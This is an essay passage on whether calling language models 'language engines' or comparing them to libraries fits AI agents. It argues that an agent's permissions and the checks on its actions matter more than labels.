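Salvaggio suggests thinking of language models as "language engines". The name has the advantage of implying power, which "autocomplete" does not, without suggesting awareness. It may also remind people that somebody built the machine and is responsible for it. Freire and colleagues cite research in which people divided the blame for harm between an AI system and its creators differently depending on whether the system was described as an agent or an instrument.

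The name "language engine" suits a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but it is less suitable for the agents of 2026, in which a harness acts on what the model writes. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, such a loop can control a series of decisions even though the model only ever predicts text. "Language engine" is still a reasonable name for the model inside an agent, but the agent's safety also depends on its permissions and the checks on what it does.

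The name "language engine" also suggests that the product is language. When an agent writes a command that deletes a file, the command matters because of its effect on the file, which doesn't depend on anyone reading it. Someone who thinks of the agent as a language engine might review what it writes but forget to check what it can access.

Other comparisons have similar faults. Freire and colleagues discuss comparing a model to a library, which draws attention to the model's dependence on human writing. But a library doesn't combine its books into new arguments or test them on a computer. Lin recommends asking which tasks a system can perform reliably, and under what conditions. An office choosing an agent to book its travel would learn more from knowing that the agent can read email, can spend up to $500 without approval, and gets one booking in fifty wrong than from hearing it called a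 language engine or AGI.
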